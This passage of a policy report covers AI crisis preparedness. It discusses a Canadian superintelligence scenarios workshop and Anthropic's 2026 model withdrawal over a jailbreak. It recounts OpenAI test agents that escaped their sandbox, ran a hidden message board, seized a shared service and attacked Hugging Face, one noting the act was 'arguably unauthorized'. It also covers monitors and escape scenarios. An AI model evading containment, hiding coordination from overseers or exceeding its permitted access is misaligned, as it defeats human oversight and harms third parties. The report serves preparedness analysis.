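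The report's scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. An order from the US Commerce Department tested that assumption in the month the report was published. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models.

More frequent updates would help, since more than two years separated the two sets of scenarios. Departments could also plan around an event instead of a date. A plan for the first six months after AI takes over most AI research would be as useful in 2028 as in 2033, provided someone in government could tell when those six months had begun.

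## Canada's national security scenarios workshop

Canada, like Britain, relies on advanced AI that foreign companies build. On 26 March 2025 about 30 people met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what such AI could mean for national security by 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

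Before the workshop, CIGI sent participants a background paper that set out the scenarios. In groups, they listed the risks in each scenario and what governments could do about them, then compared notes in a closing session. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 CIGI report on the workshop, mentions no assigned roles, injects or deadlines, so the format was closer to a seminar than to RAND's crisis games. The report quotes participants without naming them, as the ground rules required.

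### Thirty combinations, five futures

The scenarios combine answers to three questions: how fast AI improves, whether people can reliably control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. The first has five possible answers, from a stall to superintelligence by 2030. The second has two and the third has three (many developers, two or one), giving 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme combinations because they think governments usually neglect them. Three of the five scenarios they chose therefore end in superintelligence, which they define loosely as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

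| Scenario | Best AI in 2030 | Who controls it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Many companies in many countries | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI | Many companies and states, though not perfectly | Adopting AI too slowly, or handing over too much to it |
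| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Two or more companies or states | War between them |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody | Human extinction |

In the last three scenarios, recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence. Automated AI research produces AGI and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, which then speeds up the design and manufacture of its own chips. In Precarious Precipice, AI greatly speeds up research, but the remaining problems get harder, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing down or about to accelerate sharply. In AI Stall, nobody expects a takeoff before 2050.

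Every narrative opens in 2030, after the jump has or hasn't happened, so officials can't use them to rehearse the months in which AI takes over the research. The British Take-Off scenario has the same weakness. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also left out the next stage, dropping every future in which AI has reached AGI but gone no further. They expect a developer with one human-level system to run many fast copies of it and reach superintelligence almost at once. This is the weakest part of their method, because the copies would need chips, and a shortage of computing power could hold them back. If getting from AGI to superintelligence took two years, a government would have more to decide in that time than in any of the five scenarios.

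They also paired the less capable systems only with good control, reasoning that weaker AI is easier to control. Precarious Precipice mentions agents that might slip out of control but assumes that control has greatly improved. OpenAI's agents were well short of superintelligence when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the participants feared

The organisers split Hypercompetition into a race between companies and a race between states, and Hyperpower into an American version and a Chinese one, which made seven discussions in total.

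In the AI Stall scenario, participants thought that wider use of existing AI would be enough to transform their work. Cheap, capable systems would let lone attackers do things that once took expertise, and security services might be slow to notice. Foreign governments could also interfere in Canada through private AI companies.

In Precarious Precipice, a country that adopts AI too slowly loses the economic strength that pays for its defence, but adopting it too fast makes its critical systems fragile and leaves people with less and less say in decisions. No country can keep adoption at a safe level if its competitors press ahead. One participant added that after "deep automatization" people would no longer know how to do the work by hand.

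In the company version of Hypercompetition, five firms have superintelligence: two American, two Chinese and one from another country. Each firm answers to a chief executive and a few colleagues, and governments either leave the firms alone or take orders from them. In the state version, the United States and China each have one superintelligent system. Participants compared this to the Cold War and worried that one side might strike first because it had misjudged how far behind it was.

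That fear was strongest in Hyperpower, where several people named nuclear confrontation as the main risk. A rival that believed a superintelligence existed might attack before the gap grew too wide, even if the belief was wrong. Players in Intelligence Rising and in RAND's Cyber Surprise also considered attacking or sabotaging the leader. The Ottawa participants were predicting what others would do rather than choosing for themselves, so their agreement adds only a little to that evidence.

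Some participants called the Chinese-controlled version of Hyperpower "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody in that discussion identified any benefit. Participants were less worried about the American-controlled version because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics ended that alliance, some participants' answer was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". The answer was candid about Canada's position but gave a government little to act on.

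The group discussing Rogue ASI expected events to move faster than anyone could make decisions. They considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide but conceded that this would cause mass starvation. Cold War plans for surviving a nuclear attack, which included stockpiles, paper records and citizen defence brigades, seemed a better model. One participant compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add an emergency plan for the early stages. Governments would isolate or destroy the data centre running the AI and, if it had already escaped, shut down the internet and much of the world's computing. They think prevention would be far safer, since such an AI might talk people out of acting.

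### Acting on every scenario at once

The report's main recommendation is that governments start preparing immediately, including for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that so much is at stake that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This is a good argument for planning, which costs little, but a weaker one for expensive policies, because a small chance of catastrophe could justify almost any of them.

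Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into two groups. "No regrets" measures, such as defending networks, detecting new pathogens, protecting whistleblowers and keeping offline archives, would help in most futures. "Necessary bets" matter mainly in one scenario. A cautious government would carry out the first group and keep the second ready, but they suggest that it may have to implement both as soon as possible, since there might be no time later.

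Some of the bets work against each other, however. The one for AI Stall is to remove regulations that hold back adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include an international limit on how much of society AI may automate. Antitrust action against a Hyperpower would keep more developers at the frontier, and all of them would have to be monitored under a treaty to prevent a rogue superintelligence. A government can draft all these policies but can't have them all in force at once, so it would need triggers for deciding which to use. One participant asked what "objective measures and milestones" to track. The report recommends monitoring with such triggers but doesn't propose any.

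The most drastic recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Canadian officials may not have endorsed this, even though the Privy Council Office co-hosted the event, because the report's contents need not reflect the views of the participants or their employers. RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian network of security researchers, blurs the distinction between the report and the participants' views in a policy paper that attributes to the exercise itself the conclusion that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years.

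The organisers' choices also made that conclusion likely. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to promote international action on such risks, and it gave the participants a set of scenarios weighted towards superintelligence. The summaries of the discussions mostly refer to "some" or "several" contributors, so a reader can't tell how many people shared a particular fear. One day of conversation can produce a good list of questions for a longer exercise, but it can't show whether Canada has the legal powers to respond. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and claim to have produced little more than such a list.

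The workshop brought together people who seldom discuss the subject with one another. Multiple participants said it was the first time they had done so, and hoped there would be more such meetings. One observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". The workshop report cites a paper from February 2026, so it came out at least ten months after the workshop, even though it warns that superintelligence could be only one or two years away.

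### Planning for AI that other countries build

Canada has famous AI researchers and its own AI developer, Cohere, but the leading companies train their models elsewhere. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) acknowledges that Canadian organisations depend on foreign computing providers and that almost all the specialised chips come from abroad. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy in June, he said that Canada "lacks the leverage to push back" (AP, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026).

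RAS-NSA argues that such a country has reason to plan for AGI, and that calling this planning pointless "has the logic backwards". A government that can't stop an intelligence explosion in California still has to deal with the effects on its own hospitals, banks and power stations, and it may have less warning than Washington.

Canada has the most freedom to act at home. It can decide which services may depend on a foreign model, practise running them without it, and give officials the power to isolate a data centre in Canada. These measures don't require a developer's cooperation, and they would also help if a foreign government cut off access to a model, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The participants who hoped to keep good relations with the United States had no plan for losing access.

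Getting a warning is harder, because Canada has no obvious way to make an American company reveal how much of its research is now done by AI. The Canadian AI Safety Institute can test models that are available to it, but it would have to learn this from an ally, a voluntary disclosure by the company or a leak. An agreement with the US government to share such figures would help Canada more than another set of scenarios.

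Middle powers can also try to shape the rules. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want them to start drafting agreements that the United States and China could join later, and Cass-Beggs has given a talk on Canada's part in an *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*. Carney's strategy also proposes a coalition of democracies that would pool research, computing power and purchasing, with the stated purpose of offering an alternative to the dominant AI companies. Such a group might get earlier access to new models in return for its business, but it could hardly halt a training run in another country. In the AI Futures Project's game, even China had too little to bargain with.

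Countries without superintelligence also have an interest in who gets it. One participant said the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled it. That is true of Hyperpower, and a middle power would prefer several suppliers. But in Rogue ASI the danger comes from the least careful developer, and each additional developer increases the chance of a fatal mistake.

### What Ottawa did next

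By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Canadian government had held a second workshop or responded formally to the report. Several of the government's later policies overlap with what the participants wanted, but there is no evidence that the workshop influenced those policies.

The June strategy promises C$50 million for the AI Safety Institute and says Canada will work with frontier developers to protect critical systems from advanced AI. The rest of its chapter on protecting Canadians is mostly about privacy, deepfakes, elections and product certification, and contains no plan for AGI. *AI for All, Security for Whom?* (Eom, 2026) describes the strategy as an industrial policy written in the language of security. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the government pledged to treat AI as critical infrastructure, on a par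 with energy and defence. At the workshop, some participants had wanted to give certain AI labs critical infrastructure status so that the labs could share information relevant to national security.

In September Carney proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the new body would evaluate AI models before their release. Canada could take part without having a leading AI developer, so the project suits a middle power. But pre-release tests could come too late in the three superintelligence scenarios, as they would in Britain's Take-Off scenario.

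The AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the global safety board urgent on 3 December but would not confirm that it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He spoke days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected about 125,000 documents. He announced C$2 million for the AI Safety Institute to research cyberdefence.

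Canada published its first national security strategy in more than 20 years on 29 October. The 13-page document lists frontier AI as a challenge alongside great-power rivalry, climate change and pandemics, but BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* described it as a broad summary of intentions rather than detailed guidance. On the same day, Carney announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, 32 times what the June strategy had promised the AI Safety Institute.

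The strategy commits Canada to prepare for "all scenarios up to and including war", as Defence24's *Canada focuses on sovereignty. Carney announces the 'Plan for a stronger Canada'* reports. The details are to follow. According to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026), the government will propose new security laws within a year and review the whole intelligence system, including its legal powers. Those plans could cover an AI emergency. The government has promised to update the strategy within four years, so the next version could appear as late as October 2030, the year in which all five workshop scenarios are set.

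## Two real crises in 2026 and what they showed about readiness

This planning can be compared with two real emergencies from the summer of 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In both cases people had to notice that something was wrong, work out who could act and tell the others involved, as players do in RAND's games. Neither event was an intelligence explosion, since no AI system was training its successor and capabilities did not increase suddenly while officials deliberated.

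### From release to recall in four days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find flaws in their own software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

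By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how the government heard about it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

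Senior officials, including Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met on Friday morning. Officials say they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that when they asked to speak to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, they were told he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic calls the retreat story "absolutely false". A person close to the company says officials first asked for Amodei around noon, had him on the phone within 75 minutes and could have spoken to other senior leaders in the meantime.

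An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials and argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to matter. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a formal order at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

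Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, but it is less clear who made the decision. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, Amazon's call may have settled an argument already under way. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that influence over AI policy passed that month from two advisers, one stepping back and the other about to leave, to a broader group of officials and aides.

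### An export with nothing shipped

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited. One regulates exports to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

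The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", including people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents. That group included some of Anthropic's staff. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

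Two news agencies obtained the letter and described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (*Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Business Standard). Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald). Both accounts could be true if the letter named the general risk covered by the regulation but offered no evidence about Fable. Anthropic also says it received no specific details.

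The legal authority for the controls is doubtful. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export, but only if somebody releases the technology itself. Fable users read the model's replies but never see its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In 2016 the department said that potential access is not a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It could argue that a foreign company can train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, which Anthropic itself has complained about. According to the law review, this argument is unconvincing because the rules already exempt software in the form that computers run, and people can reverse engineer that too. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One company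 sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls.

The order also contradicted a ten-day-old policy. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day vetting period for new models, according to CEPA, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the executive order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. After the takedown, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A company that had planned its launch around the published policy would have had no reason to expect this.

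### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on protocols for future releases, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to consider bringing the controls back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

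Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was never dangerous. In one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask. This is good evidence about the flaws the report describes. But testing older models on those flaws can't show whether someone else would soon find a worse bypass, and an official might have worried about that too, since one company had found a bypass within two days of the launch.

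The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting one, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point. It might score high on the third, because by Anthropic's description it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. A company that cared most about the first point and a government that cared most about the third would still disagree. To serve as a trigger, the scale would also need a rule for combining the scores, a scorer both sides trust, and a threshold for taking a model off the market. Anthropic has promised a team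 to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and has offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of a safety test. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents went looking for the answers elsewhere.

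The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
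| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the shared service. OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild their message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
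| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face responded well to the break-in, which began on a Saturday. The company probably caught it on the Monday, since the compromise ended that day and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". It used its own AI to analyse the intrusion and recognised that an autonomous agent system was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But those records did not lead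 it to OpenAI. When it reported the attack to law enforcement, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not know it was reporting another AI company.

OpenAI detected the problem eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. Agents had spent those six days working their way into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to have it replace some passwords and access keys found in the investigation, and only afterwards realised that the agents had probably carried out the attack already in the news.

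People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. One team knew about the message board and the internet access in late May. The on-call staff who handled the June alert also recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But in July, the leaders responsible for responding to the crash didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Their repairs wiped it by chance, and the agents had a new one a day after testing resumed.

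Stopping the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, might only have postponed the attack, because the agents quickly bypassed the July repairs. The responders also needed to understand that agents in separate tests were sharing what they had learned. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Real time and game time

The people involved in June had about as long as players get. In July the delays were of a kind that games usually skip.

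| Stage | Time taken in 2026 | Time in exercises |
|---|---|---|
| A company answers a government ultimatum | 90 minutes | RAND players have two hours for a whole crisis, including the briefings |
| A government goes from a warning to an order | About a day | RAND players choose a response in under an hour |
| The victim of an attack learns whose agents did it | 7 days after catching it | Robot Insurgency players learn a week after the attack that nobody controls the agents |
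| A developer goes from first seeing its agents misbehave to recognising the attack | 55 days | The game begins after the attack |
| A company and a government agree to lift an order | 18 days | The game has usually ended |

In one respect, Anthropic's leaders had a harder 90 minutes than players have in a turn of RAND's exercise. RAND's players can question an expert before they choose, but Anthropic's leaders, by the company's account, got a deadline and no explanation. A useful exercise for a developer would therefore give its executives an order without reasons and see whether they comply first and argue afterwards.

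The 55 days are harder to rehearse. They would fit into a single turn of the AI Futures Project's game and pass in a little over two minutes in Intelligence Rising, so no player could read the June alert and decide that it didn't justify stopping a test. To include that decision, designers would have to start the exercise weeks before the crisis and hide the important alert among dozens of harmless ones.

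Such delays would be more dangerous in an intelligence explosion. If AI research were running at ten times its ordinary pace, a developer that took 55 days to understand its own agents' behaviour would make about 18 months of ordinary progress in the meantime. The models in the July tests changed little from week to week, and OpenAI could still stop the runs once it understood what was happening. In June, Anthropic switched off its models within hours because it controlled the computers they ran on and the models did not resist. Neither crisis showed what would happen if a model had copied itself elsewhere, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

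### What the planners had foreseen

RAND's players had foreseen the problem of slow attribution. In the real incident in July, it took a week to find out who was responsible, even though Hugging Face knew early that the attacker was an AI system. The confusion could have done more harm, but nobody died, and OpenAI identified itself before anyone had accused a foreign state.

Unclear authority had also been a problem in the games. In June, the American government took no more than a day to find a law it could use, but that law was meant for a different purpose. A doubtful power can be enough in an emergency if the company obeys, and Anthropic obeyed while disagreeing publicly. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a proper statutory process. A company that fought in court might have kept its model online, or at least made the next few days much less predictable.

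The third familiar problem was poor visibility into companies. RAND's players assumed that developers knew things the government didn't, but in July the people in charge of responding to incidents at OpenAI did not know what their own colleagues had seen. If a government with the legal right to question those leaders had done so on 5 July, it would have received an honest but badly incomplete answer. Inspectors would also need access to the alerts themselves and to the staff who handle them.

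Other features of the two crises were missing from the games. RAND's rogue agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. OpenAI's agents communicated constantly, and some divided the work among themselves. They were trying to do well in a test, so a security council would have been wrong to look for a strategic motive. Success would have gained them nothing, because the version of the test OpenAI was using did not check for what many of them were trying to prove.

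Most of the planners also failed to consider that a government might take a model away from its own allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Some organisations that lost Mythos had been using it to repair their defences, so an order meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may have temporarily increased it.

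### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped the active ExploitGym runs, locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, and delayed some of its training. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it recognised its part in the attack.

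The longer-term changes include better isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and on who can reach model weights, regular automated security tests, and stronger monitoring and alerts. OpenAI is also centralising its incident response and reviewing how it handles misbehaviour by models in training and testing. Centralising should help prevent failures like the one in July, when the people making decisions didn't know what others had already noticed. But somebody did see the June alert and judged it acceptable. A better procedure would have to specify which kinds of alert stop a test automatically and who has to agree before it restarts. On 5 July OpenAI treated the agents' takeover of a shared service as a security fault to repair, and resumed testing two days later without having asked why the agents had taken it over.

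OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The evidence for doing so is strong. While attacking Hugging Face, one agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The company had good reason to allow normally blocked actions during a test, but it could have left a monitor running to warn a person.

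However, OpenAI tuned the monitors from its investigation with hindsight, so their success in finding this kind of behaviour is only weak evidence that they would catch a different kind. The monitors also depend on models reasoning in words people can read, a practice OpenBrain abandons in *AI 2027*.

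## From scenarios to government contingency plans

OpenAI could make specific changes after July because a real attack had shown which of its arrangements didn't work. Governments would rather find the faults in their own arrangements without being attacked. A scenario can help if somebody turns it into a list of things officials must be able to do. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what law would let it order the owner of the computers to switch them off. Even if officials disagree about how likely the escape is, they can discover that one of these questions has no answer.

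### Planning for capabilities

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those ranked highest. Pandemic influenza topped the British list from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider too unlikely. An intelligence explosion could easily be left out for both reasons until shortly before it happened.

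Capability-based planning starts from the response needed. Defence planners ask what their forces must be able to do across many possible wars, and in the 2000s the US Department of Homeland Security similarly listed the capabilities needed for domestic emergencies. But 12 of the 15 scenarios behind that list involved terrorism, so it favoured capabilities against terrorists.

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this by deciding in advance how their scenarios should differ. They chose four classes of danger and three two-way distinctions for each.

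| Class | How the scenarios differ |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI; the harm is tangible or not; recursive self-improvement has happened or not |
| Concentration of power | Somebody intends the outcome or not; the user has authority or not; AI acts alone or needs human approval |
| AI and biology | Somebody intends the outcome or not; the user has authority or not; few or many hold the AI |
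| AI and cyberattacks | Somebody intends the outcome or not; few or many hold the AI; AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Three distinctions give eight combinations per class, so four classes should produce 32 scenarios. The library has fewer, and the paper gives the total as both 28 and 29. Recursive self-improvement is a deliberate variable only in the loss-of-control class, so a planner can't systematically compare a company that gains power by automating its research with one that gains power some other way.

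The list of capabilities is equally methodical. Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power", and the full list has 65 of them. For every capability in every scenario, a rater writes down reasons and then answers five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, from 1 (no better than doing nothing) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis)?
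- How much harm would it do, from 1 (cost and effort only) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk)?

The raters also have to say when the government acts. They use the earliest moment when a well-meaning government that already had the capability would know to use it and could still reach the target. Without this rule, one rater might imagine officials isolating a data centre on the first day and another on the tenth.

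The method then draws on robust decision making, which favors options that do acceptably well in many futures over those that do best in the most likely one. Under the paper's "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for each scenario that needs it, if it helps at least partly (a rating of 2 or more) and does no severe harm (a rating of 2 or less). All scenarios count equally, so no one has to estimate how probable each one is.

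### A small matrix

This invented example has one scenario from each class. In each cell, the first number is how much a capability helps and the second is how much harm it does. A dash means the scenario doesn't call for that capability.

| | Self-improving AI escapes | Officials use AI to rig an election | AI-designed virus spreads | AI agents attack the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a lead agency and emergency team | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
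| Suspend a public AI service | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cut power to a data centre | 3, 2 | – | – | 2, 3 |
| Test sewage for new viruses | – | – | 3, 1 | – |

A lead agency is of little use against a rigged election, since the agency may answer to the people rigging the vote. Suspending an AI service comes too late once a virus is spreading. Cutting power to a data centre during the grid attack does severe harm because hospitals far from the attack also depend on that data centre.

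The next table counts the no-regret points, first with all four scenarios and then with one left out.

| | All four | No rigged election | No virus | No escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Suspend a service | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cut power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test sewage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the analyst includes all four scenarios, the lead agency and the power to suspend a service tie for first place. The lead agency ranks first if the analyst leaves out the rigged election, and the power to suspend a service ranks first if the virus is left out. Without the escape scenario, cutting power to a data centre drops to last and looks like a waste of money.

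A government might instead want to insure only against the worst case, the scenario in which the AI escapes. It would then keep the capabilities that have no substitute in that scenario. If only cutting the power could stop the AI, the ability to do that would come first. This approach works only if the scenarios include an escape.

Even if planners treat all scenarios equally, their opinions about which dangers matter still affect the results, because a danger counts for more when more scenarios describe it. Adding two more virus scenarios like the first would rank sewage testing equal to suspending AI services, although nobody had argued that epidemics were becoming more likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this. Because they use fixed distinctions, readers can see the choice they made, and another team could choose different distinctions and compare the results.

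### What the pilot found

The published results come from a trial in which four of the paper's five authors rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and no capability got more than two ratings per scenario. Anyone rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would have to assess 1,820 combinations and give up to 9,100 answers. The paper suggests dividing the work among experts and perhaps using language models for some of the scoring, after checking them against human judgement.

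Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came out ahead under nearly every rule. If a larger study confirms this, officials who disagree about how much risk to accept could still agree on where to start. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions can help in almost every emergency but is rarely decisive, so it fell to one of 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while containing an AI system already in use rose to nine (32 per cent).

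The ratings suggest that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies already do some of the work.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. The number is high partly because a capability is defined as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it. Still, officials can't use a power to isolate a data centre unless they know which one the AI is in.

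The team also checked its library against the five worlds of GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Each crisis could happen in at least two of them, which is a fair answer to an official who calls the exercise fanciful. But only about one in seven crises fits the Slow Burn world, so somebody who expects AI progress to stall could still dismiss most of them.

Britain already has a process that could use such a list. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's emergency-response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in the results. However, the national risk register treats AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, and no department is responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two first steps that need few resources: choosing a lead institution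 for each kind of crisis, and checking which people in AI companies, regulators and allied governments already know and trust one another. In June 2026 the White House and Anthropic disagreed about how quickly officials had reached the company's chief executive.

### Choosing a trigger

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave triggers out of their capability list, so officials can't use it to decide when to deploy or pay for anything. Sarma and colleagues address that question for RAND. They want agencies to write response options for AI that arrives sooner than expected, as they do for other contingencies, and to match each policy to the right kind of evidence. Safety measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, even before its release. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before helping displaced workers, but they need years to build the unemployment and retraining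 systems that would deliver that help.

Another RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. Its proposals include "break-glass plans" for crises, but without triggers, officials may not know when to use them.

One of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI systems "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, and whether they meet this threshold depends on what "substantially" means.

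| What counts as automated | Latest share at Anthropic | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
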